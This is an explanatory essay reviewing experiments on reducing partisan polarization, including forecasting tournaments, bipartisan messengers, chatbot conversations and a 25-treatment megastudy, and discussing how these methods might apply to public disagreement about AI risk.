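Evidence for the humility step is mixed. Harford compares forecasting to explaining how a flush toilet works, which most people find much harder than they expected, and cites research in which explaining a policy made people more moderate about it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated those policy experiments in 2021, participants became less sure that they understood the policies but did not become more moderate.

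Correlations between humility and politics are hard to interpret. Dolan's *People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which people's awareness of the limits of their knowledge was not meaningfully related to how strongly they held their political beliefs. Dolan's *Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization* (2025) describes another in which humbler people were less polarized. Both findings could be right if humility mainly affects how people regard their opponents.

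The size of the tournament's effect is unclear. Harford and Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock and Mellers helped found, both report the direction in which opinions moved but not how far. In a large enough study, a change of one or two points on a long scale would count as moderation, even if it were too small to notice in an argument. Good Judgment also says that the less polarized participants were those who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If the researchers excluded people who were assigned to forecast but gave up, the comparison would no longer be fully random, because the most stubborn partisans may have been the first to leave.

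Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, later tested whether meeting other points of view is what helps. The analysis covered 518 members of the public who forecast trends in climate, the economy and war. After making their own forecasts, they saw those of five supposed teammates, which the researchers had adapted from experts' answers. One group saw teammates who gave similar reasons to one another, and a second group saw a wide range of reasons. The second group did not feel warmer towards any political group, and rated conservatives less warmly than the first group did. The experiment had no control group of people who made no forecasts, so it cannot show whether forecasting itself helped.

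Harford points out that tournaments also take months, and most voters will never enter one. They seem better suited to small groups whose forecasts influence policy, such as congressional staff or regulatory officials, although these people may have stronger reasons than volunteers to defend their party's position.

### Messengers and remedies

An argument can persuade different people depending on who makes it. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 1,538 American adults. The vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and American states had been debating whether to require it for schoolgirls. Some participants read arguments for and against without being told who made them. Others read them alongside descriptions of fictional experts whose appearance and publications suggested their values.

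Participants divided most sharply when the experts took the sides people would expect, with a hierarchical individualist against the vaccine and an egalitarian communitarian in favour. When the experts swapped sides, the division shrank. Since the arguments stayed the same, the change must have come from who presented them. But the gap can shrink partly because people who would have supported the vaccine become warier of it. The experiment therefore shows how to increase agreement, which may not make people more accurate. The participants also read the arguments only once, and the experts were fictional.

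Changing the proposed remedy can also reduce division. People who had read about geoengineering were less divided over climate evidence than the control group. They were also slightly more concerned about climate change, although some critics had feared that hearing about a technical remedy would make people complacent. As in the vaccine study, the researchers measured opinions straight after the reading, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

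### Conversations with people and chatbots

Talking to a political opponent can reduce dislike, depending on the topic. Santoro and Broockman paired strangers from opposing parties for video calls and randomly assigned the topics. Dislike fell sharply among those who talked about their perfect day. Santoro and Broockman argue that conversations between opponents work best when they avoid areas of disagreement, and that the benefits usually do not last. Even when these conversations reduce dislike, they may not change people's forecasts of AI risk.

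Longer, more structured discussion may reduce division more. *Is deliberation an antidote to extreme partisan polarization* analyses a weekend in 2019 when more than 500 American voters met to discuss five national issues in depth. Compared with a control group, the participants moved closer together on policy and came to dislike the other party less. Technology was not among the five issues. Such gatherings are expensive, which is one reason researchers have turned to chatbots.

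*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 Americans. Each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and separately to agree or disagree with the participant. They could not have done this with human partners, because people's opinions usually match their party's.

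Kim and colleagues measured dislike as the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. This gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, talking to one from the other party that agreed reduced the gap by 5.3 points (11%), and talking to one from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points (7%). Participants' positions on the issue hardly changed.

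People who met an agreeable opponent felt warmer towards the other party, while people who met a disagreeable ally mainly felt colder towards their own, which lowers the score without making anyone friendlier to opponents. Participants also found conversations that went against their expectations less enjoyable than the others. When 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone, except that people who had met a disagreeable ally still thought their own party's views were further from theirs.

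A chatbot loses some of its influence when people think it favours the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data were skewed towards sources on the other side. The strongest version of the warning also showed OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with Trump or with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike.

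Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. That warning also reduced the share of people who reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they were not ignoring the chatbot. The warning was designed to eliminate the chatbot's persuasive effect, but most of it remained. The effect of the warning did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

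Neither chatbot experiment was about AI. A chatbot that tried to persuade people about the dangers of AI would have an extra problem, because its maker has a financial stake in what they believe. Sceptics could suspect OpenAI of exaggerating its products' power, and worried people could suspect it of playing down the risks.

### The Strengthening Democracy Challenge

Methods are hard to compare because researchers test them with different questions and different participants. The Strengthening Democracy Challenge solved this by testing many at once, as Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues report in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). They invited scholars and campaigners to submit ideas, received 252, and chose 25 with the help of a panel of experts. They then randomly assigned 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans to one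 of these treatments or to a control group.

Of the 25 treatments, 23 made people dislike the other party less. Dislike fell by an average of 5.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as it had grown over eight years. The treatments also made people share more money with supporters of the other party. Given 50 cents to share, the control group gave 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents.

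| What participants saw or did | Change in dislike of the other party |
|---|---|
| Watched a video of people with opposed politics getting on well | −10.5 |
| Read that most people in both parties are tired of polarization | −10.2 |
| Learned how far the parties' views on policy overlap | −3.4 |
| Imagined what they would believe if they had been born into other circumstances | −1.8 |
| Read that their own party would dominate politics for years | No detectable change |

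The most successful treatments barely addressed disputed issues. Showing people that they had underestimated how much the parties agreed reduced dislike about a third as much as the best video did.

Most of the reduction in dislike faded within two weeks. Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 people again from the control groups and ten of the treatments, including the seven that had reduced dislike most. Six of the ten treatments still had a detectable effect, and on average 32% of the original effect remained. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that one short online treatment is not enough, and that lasting change probably requires repeated messages from politicians, journalists, schools or social media.

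The study also tested whether people who disliked their opponents less became more willing to accept unwelcome facts, such as that the other party's president had been lawfully elected. Only five of the 25 treatments increased this willingness. Treatments that reduced dislike more tended to reduce bias about facts more, with a correlation of 0.45, so the effect on dislike accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the effect on beliefs (0.45² ≈ 0.20). With so few treatments, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The facts were about politics, and many were already settled. Nobody tested whether the treatments changed a forecast.

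Specialists predicted the results poorly. Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners who worked on polarization to forecast the effects. Both groups expected treatments that reduced dislike to also reduce support for political violence, with a correlation of about 0.5, but the actual correlation was roughly zero. Some treatments did harm. For example, a video about the collapse of democracies made people less willing to support undemocratic practices but raised support for political violence, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. Even a method that sounds sensible therefore needs to be tested on AI before anyone uses it widely.

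### Applying the methods to AI

In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and colleagues argue that vague predictions are almost impossible to prove wrong, since "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. Much political talk about AI is vague in this way. Two sides could avoid the problem by agreeing on an event, a date and a judge, for example whether METR will report by the end of the year that an AI system can complete software tasks of a certain length. They should agree before either side knows which answer will help it.

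An agreed indicator is likely to help more with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive than with forecasts of extinction. Even the best question that the adversarial collaboration found would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two sides. People may also refuse to change their views after seeing the result, as Tetlock's hedgehogs mostly did when events went against them. Agreeing on the indicator in advance would not prevent this, but it would make the refusal obvious to others.

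Conditional forecasts can show that two people disagree about less than they think. Suppose both accept the expert panel's medians, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. One of them gives the second case a 70% chance and the other gives it 10%, and for simplicity both ignore anything in between. Their overall estimates are:

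0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Suppose two people agree entirely about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and disagree only about how fast AI will progress. A poll would record one as nearly three times more worried than the other. They will know in 2030 who was right about the pace.

Conditional forecasts about policy need more care. If Congress would pass a strict testing law only after a serious accident, forecasters should expect more accidents in a future with the law than in one without it, even if the law makes AI safer, because its passage would suggest that AI had already proved dangerous. An opponent of regulation could easily misread such a forecast as evidence that the law does harm. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking what would happen if Congress chose at random whether to pass the law, but nobody can ever score the answer.

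Campbell and Kay found that Republicans were less willing to accept a forecast of warming when it came with regulation, which is a reason to publish forecasts separately from policy demands. If the same is true of AI, some readers who might have accepted a forecast of catastrophe alone will reject it when it comes with a demand for a pause. Separating the two is hard for people who think AI may kill everyone, because they can hardly avoid saying what should follow. A forecaster could instead list several responses, such as independent testing, better security against foreign theft and money for safety research, and give the expected effect of each. Nobody has shown that this would work for AI, but the geoengineering result makes it worth testing.

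The vaccine experiment suggests that sponsors from both parties would help a forecast reach more people. Voelkel and colleagues ran a more realistic test by showing participants a 2020 advertisement in which the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah both promised to accept the result of their election. The advertisement reduced support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and support for violence by 2.0. These are small changes, and it is easier for politicians from both parties to promise to accept an election result than to endorse the same probability of disaster.

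A mixed group of sponsors for an AI forecast would need to include people who disagree about the danger as well as people from both parties, since nobody has shown that the experts divide by party. It would also need funding from a mix of sources, because the warning about ChatGPT shows how much a few sentences about someone's allies can weaken an argument. Small payments for correct answers would help researchers learn what people really expect, but only on questions that can be settled soon.

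### Objections to depolarizing

Moving people towards the middle makes sense only if the truth is there, and Harford observes that centrism is not always a virtue. The middle was right in 1980, when activists and industry executives erred in opposite directions about the growth of American energy use. But someone in 1976 who averaged Lovins's forecast for 2000 and Dupree's revised one would have expected about 136 exajoules, a third too much, while Lovins's forecast was almost exactly right.

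Moderate opinion about recent AI progress has often been wrong. Persuading an enthusiast to accept the 2022 tournament's low estimates for the Mathematical Olympiad would have reduced disagreement but made the enthusiast's forecast less accurate. This does not mean that enthusiasts are right about extinction. Researchers who measure whether a method reduces disagreement should also measure, where possible, whether it makes people's forecasts more accurate.

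Some conflict also reflects real interests. Tech Policy Press' *Challenge yields experimental interventions to strengthen U.S. democracy* argues that the word "polarization" can distract from what is at stake, as in disputes over civil rights, and that it is natural to dislike a group that wants to take away your vote. But it allows that reducing hostility may give people time to deal with deeper divisions. A driver who loses work to a robotaxi and an investor who profits from it may agree on every forecast and still want opposite laws. Getting them to like each other more will not settle who should bear the cost. A calmer debate could even favour the investor, if companies keep adding taxis while people talk.

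Conflict can also bring out information, as it did when critics of engineered crops warned about resistant weeds. If efforts to reduce division had persuaded those critics to be less insistent, the public might have learned about the problem later.

Publicizing a political divide may deepen it. Someone who has never thought about AI risk could learn from a headline that the other party worries about it, and adopt the opposite view. The vaccine experiment makes this plausible, because participants divided most when each expert took the side expected of someone with that expert's values. But people tend to overestimate how far apart the parties are, and correcting that mistake can help. In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side was less extreme than they had thought reduced support for political violence by 2.8 points, more than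 any other treatment.

A journalist's choice of figures affects how divided the parties appear. An article about AI could truthfully report either the 1-point party gap in the Wisconsin poll or the 24-point gap in YouGov's. Readers who saw only the wider gap would learn which opinion members of their party are supposed to hold. Leaving it out would hide a real difference, so an honest journalist would report both.
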